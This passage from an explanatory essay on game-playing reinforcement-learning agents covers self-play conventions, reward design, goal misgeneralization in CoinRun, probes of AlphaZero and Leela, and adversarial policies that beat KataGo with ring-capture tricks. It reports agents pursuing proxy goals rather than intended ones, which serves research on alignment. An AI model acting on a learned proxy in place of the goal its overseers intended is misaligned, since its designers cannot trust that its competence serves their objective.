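| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which was alone |
| Agent with human data and self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent with human data and self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself. But it did slightly worse than average among agents that had learned from people, and even worse against a second DORA that differed only in its random seed.

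Players in Diplomacy need temporary allies. Suppose two of them can capture a region only if one attacks and the other supports the attack. Either can be the attacker, as long as both expect the same arrangement. Copies of one agent can settle on a convention during training, but a stranger may have learned the opposite one. If two agents each picked their conventions at random, they would agree on any one choice half the time, and on all of ten choices about one time in a thousand.

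This problem doesn't arise in chess or two-player Diplomacy, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If a player follows a Nash equilibrium strategy, an opponent who follows a different convention can't lower that player's average result. Seven-player Diplomacy offers no such guarantee, and it may have many equilibria whose strategies are incompatible with one another.

Here the agent learns from human data which of many workable conventions people use, whereas for AlphaStar human data helped the agent reach a first success. If the designers want an agent that plays well with people, a reward for beating copies of itself is not quite the right training reward, however often the agent receives it.

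The agent that beat SearchBot started from networks trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results when they kept using the original human-trained network to suggest actions during training and stopped the training early. The 2022 paper *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes an earlier self-play agent with the same weakness as DORA. That agent became stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

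Jacob and colleagues combined search with human imitation in Diplomacy by adding a KL penalty that kept the search close to a policy that imitated people. The resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy did, and played much better. The researchers compare the problem to a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human conventions even if its own conventions would work equally well among identical cars.

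The seven-player evidence comes mainly from games against programs that had learned from people, rather than against people. But the two DORA runs could not play well with each other, which is hard to explain unless self-play can settle on different conventions.

### Language models and right answers

A pretrained language model has a very strong prior because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding right answers teaches it to solve new kinds of problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

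They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises an earlier study, known as Limit-of-RLVR, which compared models before and after this kind of training. Training often improved pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. But with many attempts, the trained model often solved no more problems than the original, and sometimes fewer.

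Suppose the original model solves one problem in 1% of attempts and another in 0.1%. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving the first at least once and a 23% chance of solving the second. Training might raise the success rate on the first problem to 90% but also stop the model from trying the unusual approach that occasionally solved the second. Its answers would then be much better on average, but it could solve fewer problems in total.

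This is similar to VPT, where reinforcement learning improved skills the agent already had from cloning. It also supports the idea that success depends on what the starting policy can reach. But the test can't show that a problem was impossible for the original model, because a problem it solves once in 100,000 attempts would almost always remain unsolved after 256.

A model that gets no training signal from a hard problem may still improve on easier ones, and what it learns there may help it solve the hard one for the first time. The 2026 paper argues that standard training has no effective way to use easier problems this way, so the model needs outside structure before the reward becomes informative. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks.

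### Experience or priors?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI depends too much on human data. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They accept that strong priors reduced the need for exploration, but think these priors also limit what agents can achieve. They suggest that an agent trained on the human ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits. People had to run experiments and observe the results to get past such ideas, and an agent would have to do the same. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn mostly from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as exam results or the strength of a material.

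In *The Second Half*, a blog post from April 2025, the researcher Shunyu Yao draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Reinforcement learning has three parts, the algorithm, the environment and the prior, and Yao thinks researchers spent decades on the algorithm, the least important of the three. OpenAI's agents mastered Dota 2 but could not transfer what they had learned to other tasks. According to Yao, they lacked the general knowledge that a model gets from pretraining on language. Yao had also trained an early language model to play text-based games, but it needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not apply what it had learned to a new one.

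Yao thinks the breakthrough came when models could reason in words before acting. In theory this should make exploration harder, because it adds endless possible thoughts that have no direct effect on the world. But pretraining already makes a model somewhat more likely to produce useful thoughts.

Yao, Silver and Sutton agree that game agents did not carry over to open-ended tasks. Much of their disagreement is about different stages of learning. Yao explains how an agent gets started on a hard task, while Silver and Sutton focus more on how far it can go afterwards. Silver and Sutton's example, the mathematics program AlphaProof, supports both views. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and then produced about 100 million more by trial and error.

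The game agents give some support to the idea that a human prior limits how strong an agent can become. A KL penalty towards an imitating policy eventually slowed the progress of Han and colleagues' StarCraft II agent, though progress sped up once they added a penalty towards a recent version of the agent itself. A human prior limits an agent mainly if training keeps pulling the agent back towards that prior. Silver and Sutton's claim that agents trained in a human-centred way can't go beyond human knowledge is therefore too strong, at least for agents that also learn from results.

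Huang and Xiao's coding agents saw no replays but wrote StarCraft II programs that beat the built-in bots, which supports Yao's case. But algorithms can matter a great deal when the prior and the game stay the same. DeepNash and Ataraxos both learned Stratego from scratch, and Ataraxos became much stronger for less than 1% of DeepNash's estimated cost.

*Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, a post on Jason Wei's website, argues that imitation has to come first, but that to beat its teacher, an agent must then learn from its own attempts. This describes AlphaStar and VPT well, but AlphaZero shows that imitation isn't always necessary.

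Silver and Sutton have since gone further in the same direction. Kahn's *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026) reports that Silver left to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says that the company uses no pretraining and no human data, though this is an investor's description rather than an experimental result. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the company was worth $5 billion by September 2026 and that its cofounders included Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on AlphaStar and the Capture the Flag agents.

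Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). In a talk that month, he said that a true superintelligence must free itself completely from human priors (胡, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, 2026). His proposed design, OaK, would have an agent set its own subproblems and learn a skill for solving each one. But he admitted that nobody can build it yet, and that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, Oak Lab's other founder, also called training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

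If an agent starts with no human data, its designers have to provide early successes in some other way. OaK's subproblems would serve some of the same purpose as Dreamer's milestones, but the agent would have to invent them. We can't tell from the game experiments whether this can work outside a game, where there may be no fast simulator or equally weak opponent.

### Goals that training reaches and goals that are possible

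The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. The results from these games neither prove nor refute it, because they concern which goals training can reach, not which goals are possible. In VPT, for example, trial and error from a random start didn't find parameters that let the agent make a diamond pickaxe, but cloning followed by further training did. A failed training run is therefore no evidence that an intelligent agent couldn't have the goal in question. In practice, though, some goals will be much easier to train than others, and which ones will depend on the environment and prior developers start with.

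## What it means for an agent to pursue winning, tested on AlphaZero

Training may produce a strong agent without giving it the goal its designers intended. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of its games, and it beat Stockfish. But it could have done that while pursuing something that usually leads to victory, such as capturing pieces.

The goal an agent pursues is the outcome that best explains its choices. Researchers can look for this goal by predicting the agent's behavior, searching for a goal represented inside the network, or changing the situation so that different goals would lead to different actions.

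### Treating a chess program as a rational player

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the player traces the effects of electrical energy through the machine. From the *design stance*, the player works through the program's instructions. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for either method to be practical. The player could still take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the program has certain information and goals, working out the most rational move, and predicting that the program will play it.

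The intentional stance predicts AlphaZero's results better than its moves. A weaker player can't work out the best move, but can confidently predict who will win. Dennett recognised this limit, and also pointed out that the stance assumes the program is well designed, so its predictions fail wherever the design has a weakness. We can't tell from a loss alone whether AlphaZero pursued another goal or made a mistake.

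Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. But he also applied the strategy to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. A simpler description of the thermostat works just as well. Attributing a goal is most useful when it predicts something that simpler descriptions miss, such as what the agent will do in a new situation.

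### Making candidate goals come apart

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

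This is *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent had kept running into enemies instead, that would have been a failure of capability.

To make the idea precise, the researchers compare how likely the agent's behavior would be under different candidate goals. In one common model, the probability of a path τ is proportional to e^R(τ), where R(τ) is the path's reward under a given goal. Suppose the corridor agent starts in the middle, the diamond is at the left end, and only two paths are allowed, one to each end. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, an agent that pursues the right-hand end goes right with probability 0.73, and one that pursues the diamond goes right with probability 0.27. Each time the agent goes right, the odds that it is pursuing the right-hand end rather than the diamond grow by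 a factor of 2.72. After five such trials, even odds become 148 to 1. In the original corridor, the same path leads to both goals, so the odds never change.

More varied training greatly reduces the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

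Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game that rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A chess player's pieces, known as *material*, are similar to these keys. They usually help the player win, but sometimes the winning move is to give one up.

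We can test several candidate goals for AlphaZero in this way:

| Candidate goal | Situation that separates it from winning |
|---|---|
| Having more material than the opponent | A sacrifice that forces checkmate |
| Winning quickly or by a large margin | A position that is already won |
| Playing safely | A position where only a risky-looking attack wins |
| Reaching positions that the network rates highly | A position that the network misjudges |

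### Reward as a goal

An agent might also pursue the reward itself. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally won't. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can't do both.

In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the AI to put the trash away, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The AI doesn't need to represent the reward for this to happen. Even if it later learns what the button does, its training has given it no reason to press the button itself.

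Turner argues that we shouldn't expect agents to seek reward just because training selects for agents that get a lot of it, since training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about other things. He also argues that theorems guaranteeing that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward don't apply to real-world agents, which can't try everything.

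According to a note added in 2023, the essay is about policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO. Its argument fits AlphaZero least, because AlphaZero's search looks ahead through possible games and uses the exact result of any it follows to the end. Given unlimited time, the search would find the move with the best guaranteed result, whatever habits the network had learned.

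Each AlphaZero search in training used 800 simulations, too few to try every way of playing the next two moves. With about 35 legal moves in a position, there are about 1,225 ways. Early in a game, the search therefore depends almost entirely on the network's value estimates. The network learned these from past results, so they could be based on something that usually, but not always, accompanies winning.

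The two parts could conflict. Suppose we edited the trained program's rules so that giving checkmate counted as a loss, but left its network unchanged. A short search would still lead the program towards positions that used to be winning, because the network would still rate them highly. Once checkmate was one move away, the search would reach the new result and the program would avoid that move.

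AlphaZero also can't be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it has no way to get the reward without winning. Its simulator contains only the board and the rules, so no move it considers could interfere with how the program records the result. For AlphaZero, the more useful question is whether it pursues winning or something that usually goes with winning.

### Careless play in won positions

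AlphaZero received the same reward for a quick win as for a slow one, with no discount for later results. Suppose one move leads to a certain win in 10 moves and another to a certain win in 40. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, they would be worth about 0.90 and 0.67. Without a discount, both are worth 1, so the reward does not favor the faster win.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, seems to behave this way. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reports that Leela gave pieces away for nothing in won endgames. The 50-move rule allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Leela played properly only when this rule was about to turn its win into a draw, and then it won.

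This is one user's account, but others made similar complaints. A participant in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020) says Leela's endgame results are quite good but the games are "just ugly". In another thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a user argues that winning sooner doesn't matter. If it did, the user says, chess would award 1.1 points for a win in 90 moves and 1.2 for a win in 80, and Leela would learn to win faster.

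The careless play is evidence that Leela pursues winning, at least more than it pursues material. A program that valued its pieces for their own sake would keep them, while one that pursued only the result could give them away as long as it still won, but would have to play more carefully as the 50-move limit approached. The user reported both the giveaways and the later care.

Leela's developers later gave the network an extra output, the "moves left head". It predicts how many more moves the two players will make before the game ends (Haque et al., 2021). The program can use this prediction to choose moves that lead to a quicker result.

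In Go, the equivalent problem is indifference to the margin of victory. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) discusses how programs like AlphaZero can play moves that needlessly give up points, because every win counts the same. If only the result matters, a program that is ahead should give up five points to raise its chance of winning from 97% to 99%. A program that is behind should choose a gamble with a 10% chance of winning by one point and a 90% chance of losing by forty over a certain loss by three.

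KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, deals with this by adding a small bonus for points to the value its search maximises. When two moves are about equally likely to win, the search favours the one with the larger expected lead. Both this bonus and Leela's extra output add a preference that was not in the original reward.

### What AlphaZero's network learned about chess

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used *probes* to find out what AlphaZero's network represents. A probe is a simple formula for predicting something, such as whether the king is safe, from the activity inside a network. If it succeeds, the network contains that information in an accessible form. Many human chess concepts were easier to predict from the network's inner layers than from its raw input, so the network had evidently computed them from the position.

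The researchers also tried to predict the network's value estimates from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the estimates depended mainly on material. Concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

This suggests that AlphaZero first used material as a rough guide to winning, then learned when that guide was misleading. If a player is a rook ahead but about to be checkmated, a network that only counts pieces will predict the wrong result. Self-play produces many such games, so training can correct the mistake. The keys-and-chests agent, by contrast, never saw a training level with too many keys.

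Probes show what information a network contains, but not whether the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues say their method measures only correlation. Their probes also reconstructed the concepts imperfectly, so AlphaZero's version of king safety, for example, may differ from a human's.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four top grandmasters learned new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero. The study describes one difference between their objectives and AlphaZero's, which is that AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions assuming both sides play optimally. A person might set a trap because a particular opponent is likely to fall for it, but AlphaZero's training gave it no such reason because it always played against a copy of itself.

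### Looking ahead without search

If the goal were represented only in AlphaZero's search, the network alone might just be a collection of habits. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was true of Leela's policy network, run without search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each had a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and at least one more move by the player.

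The researchers changed each position slightly, in a way that affected which move was best. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the changed position. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the original activity for that square must have held information the network was using.

The square where the player's *second* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers lowered the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, replacing the activity of the most important other square lowered the odds by a factor of only about 1.7.

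Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carried information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the network considers future moves when choosing the current one. The researchers do not suggest it does so in every position, and they deliberately chose puzzles likely to require it.

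*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied longer sequences and found weaker signs that the network looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players. The network also considers alternatives, and when Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line of play, it often switched to another. A fixed habit would be unlikely to adapt this way, but a network can look ahead for something other than winning, such as safe positions.

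### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

In some puzzles, an earlier layer of Leela's network favours the winning move but the final output does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) call these "forgotten puzzles" in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They found them by passing the network's activity after each of its 15 layers through the final output stage, which showed the move the network would choose if it stopped at that point.

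The researchers collected 8,648 chess positions. The correct move led to a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68%. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate. The researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead tests and found that the network still represented the winning continuation.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move its policy chose, even though the same network produces both the policy and the value estimate. Langosco and colleagues found a similar split in CoinRun, where the part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated rewards had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

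Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had biased the later layers toward safe play. To test this, they adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the adjusted network failed 129 puzzles that the original had solved.

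This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it may not fully explain them. With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a bolder network would do better on them even if it hadn't already found the solution. The researchers also tested this cause in only one network.

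On these positions, the search that Leela uses in training put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. If the positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move, so the training reward did not cause the mistakes. The positions probably never came up, so the network applied a habit that works well in ordinary games. With enough search, the complete program also found the correct moves.

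About a quarter of the general puzzles the network solved involved a sacrifice, so it isn't generally unwilling to give up material. Its preference for safety is better described as a learned proxy for winning, which usually favors winning moves but occasionally leads the network away from them.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Puzzles come from fairly normal games, but researchers can find positions much less familiar to a program by training an opponent to look for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, which also learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

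The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker.

The new attacker won by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, a group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. The attacker placed a small group of stones, KataGo surrounded it with a ring, and the attacker then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo had many chances to save the ring but didn't take them.

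The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker was otherwise a very weak player and lost to human amateurs.

People can use the same trick. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

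AlphaZero's method has similar weaknesses. According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a Go-playing replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica had no search, and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

### Trying to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

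| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, to May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on rings, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
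| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The defender from the nine rounds rarely lost to attackers it had trained against, and the new attacker rarely beat it at 4,096 simulations. But none stopped every attack, and most of the successful attacks still used rings. In a discussion of the blog post *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirms that the new attacker's strategy and the attack on the vision transformer also use rings, although they look different at first.

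The developer has also suggested that KataGo learned to judge whether a group is safe by looking at small areas, a method that fails for large rings. He thought the cause might be KataGo's type of network, which processes an image through small local patches. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in the vision transformer, so that type of network can't be the only cause. They suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may never discover that they both misjudge rings.

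AlphaStar's league trained exploiters alongside its main agents to find weaknesses of this kind. Both Go research teams suggest that a population of agents, or a method like DeepNash's, might be more robust than ordinary self-play, but neither team tested this in Go.

### A gap in skill or a different goal?

KataGo's losses might mean that it pursues winning but misjudges rings of stones, or that it pursues positions its network rates as winning, and those ratings are usually but not always right. Some evidence supports each explanation.

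KataGo's predictions suggest a gap in skill, because it seems to miss the danger rather than see it and carry on regardless. Wang and colleagues found that it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, until the estimate collapsed, often just one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can keep giving itself a high chance of winning for many moves after its position is beyond saving. Deeper search also makes the attack less successful, as we would expect if looking further ahead helped KataGo avoid some of its mistakes.

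The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had the skill to reach the coin and could see it on the screen, but usually went past it. We have no similar evidence that KataGo detects a threat to its ring and does not respond to it.

However, KataGo's value estimates guide its search, and the attacker exploits positions where those estimates are wrong. KataGo builds the ring because its network rates the resulting positions highly, much as the CoinRun agent goes right because that always led to a reward in training. Both agents act competently on something that matched the designers' objective in training but no longer does.

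The defences don't show whether the fault was in KataGo's skill or its goal, because more varied training can improve an agent's skill or correct its goal. Training on rings made KataGo better at dealing with them, but training with randomly placed coins also helped the CoinRun agent.

The two explanations are hard to separate because AlphaZero and KataGo use the value estimate both to predict who will win and to guide the search toward promising positions. A wrong estimate is therefore both a mistaken prediction and a misleading target. The explanations can be distinguished only when the search reaches the end of a game, where the program uses the actual result even if the network would have rated the position differently. The program would have no reason to make this substitution if the value estimate were itself the goal.

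So "pursues winning but misjudges some positions" describes the complete programs better. It explains why they beat strong players, why Leela can be careless when it is far ahead, and why more search helps against attacks. We can't infer from this that the network represents winning as a goal, since the program's rules supply the final result.

The description fits Leela's policy network less well when it plays without search. In the forgotten puzzles, the network had found the winning move and its value estimate favoured that move, but it played a safer one, so better knowledge of the position would not obviously have helped. The network seems to pursue something closer to safe play than to winning in those positions, and the complete program corrects this only if it searches for long enough.

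## What OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the Minecraft agents pursued

AlphaZero's only reward was for the result of the game, so the other goals it might have pursued were things that usually accompany winning. The other agents might have pursued a wider range of goals, because OpenAI Five was also rewarded for gaining gold and destroying towers, AlphaStar was penalized for departing from human play, and the Minecraft agents learned from milestones, human recordings or both. The goal that best predicts one of these agents' choices could therefore be the designers' objective, the training reward or what people usually do.

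Mistakes complicate the comparison, because an unskilled agent can look like one with a different goal. If a behavior made winning less likely but earned extra training reward, the agent was probably following the reward. If it reduced both the chance of winning and the training reward, the agent more likely lacked a skill. DeepMind's 2017 StarCraft II agents, which mined but never built an army, were following the reward and also lacked skill.

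### OpenAI Five's bad habits

For a while, OpenAI Five's heroes grouped together in one lane, which Berner and colleagues say earned quick rewards at the expense of larger ones later. Training began with a horizon of 60 seconds, which leaves a reward five minutes away with less than 1% of its weight, so grouping may then have been the right way to maximise the discounted reward. With the final horizon of 840 seconds, the same reward keeps 70% of its weight, and grouping looks more like a failure to find a better strategy.

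Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team, is an easier case. It stays in one place until someone attacks it. Killing it yields the Aegis, which earned every hero 5 points before the adjustment for time, as much as winning the match. Early in training, the agents were too weak to kill Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to approach it. Avoiding it lost them both reward and an advantage in the match, so the problem was a lack of exploration. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, from zero to the full value, so that even weak heroes could sometimes kill it.

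Similarly, if a new action usually did harm at first, the agent might quickly learn never to take it, and so never discover the few situations where it helped.

The second agent, Rerun, had a different problem with Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. Once the heroes began using it, Rerun's reward and skill rating both fell. When OpenAI banned the item, the agent kept improving. Hand-written rules chose which items to buy, so a preference for the weapon can't explain the decline. OpenAI suspects that the Rapier made rewards vary so much that the value function could no longer predict them. The original agent may have avoided the problem because it encountered the item only after its heroes had begun sharing all their rewards equally.

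### More wins for the same reward

An OpenAI researcher accidentally found that setting 128 of OpenAI Five's roughly 159 million parameters to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version, while the shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training had not found this change because the algorithm optimizes the shaped reward.

The reward did not rise, even though it includes winning. After the program subtracts the opponents' reward, each hero gets 5 points for a victory and −5 for a defeat, so raising the win rate from 50% to 55% adds 0.5 points to the average. Either the heroes lost a similar amount elsewhere, for example by collecting less gold, or the gain was too small to notice among the other rewards. With discounting over an 840-second horizon, 0.5 points at the end of a 45-minute match are worth only 0.02 at the start.

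OpenAI Five played better when 128 of its network's parameters were set to zero, which suggests that training was not pushing the network towards winning alone. This is weaker evidence about what the heroes pursued during a match, because most networks would probably improve with the right change to their parameters. Changing the same parameters in random directions always made the agent weaker, and OpenAI could not explain why setting them to zero helped. The parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment, in which they represented how far the heroes would share their rewards. Zeroing them might have made the heroes more or less selfish, but OpenAI reports no test of this.

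A better test would use a situation in which winning and collecting reward call for different actions. Suppose that after 30 minutes the team could safely destroy the enemy's ancient and end the match, or first spend five more minutes destroying the three towers and two barracks in another lane. Even if these all fell at the last moment, each hero would gain about 2.5 points from them, after the time multiplier and discounting, and lose about 1.5 from the delayed victory. An agent that maximised its training reward would therefore wait if the risk was small, although waiting would gain nothing for an agent that pursued only winning. OpenAI has published replays of its matches, but Berner and colleagues don't report what the agent did in such situations.

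OpenAI Five's style of play fits equally well with pursuing victory or pursuing the full shaped reward, which also includes large rewards for destroying buildings. "Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports that early in training, the agent sought large group fights instead of building up resources. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45. Later it pressed its advantage when ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. This is hard to explain if the agent valued gold for its own sake.

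### Reading plans from the network's memory

Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent planned its attacks on towers or just did as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They trained small extra networks to make predictions from its memory, like the probes other researchers used on AlphaZero. One network predicted whether the team would win, and others predicted whether a particular hero would soon help destroy each enemy building.

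Most 34-second pieces of training data didn't include the end of a match, so the win predictor usually learned from its own later estimates. If it gave a 60% chance of winning at the end of a piece, the algorithm used 60% as the target for every moment in that piece. The building predictions discounted later events, with a horizon of two minutes. If a hero was certain to help destroy a tower in one minute, the correct prediction was about 0.61.

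In the first match against OG, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning dropped after about five minutes, when it unexpectedly lost three heroes. At around 18 minutes, it killed three opponents in a row, gathered its heroes in the middle lane and estimated a 95% chance of winning. When the researchers replayed this match to versions of Rerun from different stages of training, the later versions' predictions were closer to OpenAI Five's, although the two agents had trained separately.

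The tower predictions are more revealing because they reflected what the heroes would do, not just whether the tower would fall. In one attack, two heroes' predictions rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero when human players chased them away. The team's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later anyway. In another attack, all five heroes were close to destroying a tower when a few defenders arrived. Most of the heroes left to chase the defenders, and their predictions fell too.

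This is good evidence that the agent's memory contained information about what its heroes would do next. Training the building predictors did not change the rest of the network, so it could not have put that information there, although training the win predictor did have a small influence on the network. But a predictor could also forecast a tower's fall from the fact that two heroes are attacking it undefended, even if the network had no plan. To show that the agent used a plan, researchers would have to alter the stored information and see whether the heroes acted differently, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela's chess network. The OpenAI team reports no experiment of this kind, and its examples come from a single match.

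One part of the system, a separate program that picked heroes before a match, did choose actions by their effect on winning. Teams take turns picking, so the program chose the hero with the best predicted chance of winning against the opponent's strongest replies. It used OpenAI's estimates for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. These estimates reflected the agent's own weaknesses. The hero Earthshaker, for example, had a low value because the agent had trouble aiming one of that hero's abilities.

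### Could the public exploit OpenAI Five?

OpenAI held its four days of public games partly to find out whether unusual play could consistently beat the agent. In 7,257 games, 29 different teams beat the agent a total of 42 times, which was about 1% of the games that people did not abandon.

These results make it unlikely that the agent pursued something only loosely correlated with winning, but they don't rule out a hidden weakness like KataGo's. A team that found a reliable trick could have won repeatedly, and the published totals don't show how the 42 wins were divided. One team could have won as many as 14. Four days of human play is also a much weaker search for weaknesses than training another agent to beat it.

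### AlphaStar's human habits

AlphaStar's interface let it select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which people cannot do, and choose targets outside the camera view more accurately than a human. If AlphaStar pursued only winning, we would expect it to use these abilities wherever they helped. Vinyals and colleagues say it did not seem to, and attribute this to the human prior. They cite Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player and member of the team, who found its control excellent but not superhuman. They report no direct test of the explanation, and their agent without human data was too weak for a useful comparison.

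An earlier version, which beat TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018, also behaved like a person in some ways. It could see every visible unit on the map without moving a camera, but it switched between areas about 30 times a minute, about as often as the two professionals. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either of them. DeepMind attributes this partly to its early training on human replays.

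These habits fit AlphaStar's training objective, which included a penalty for departing from human play. They would also fit an agent that pursued only winning but had never discovered a better way to use its controls. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train the finished agent further without the penalty. If it began to use its extra abilities, the penalty had probably held it back.

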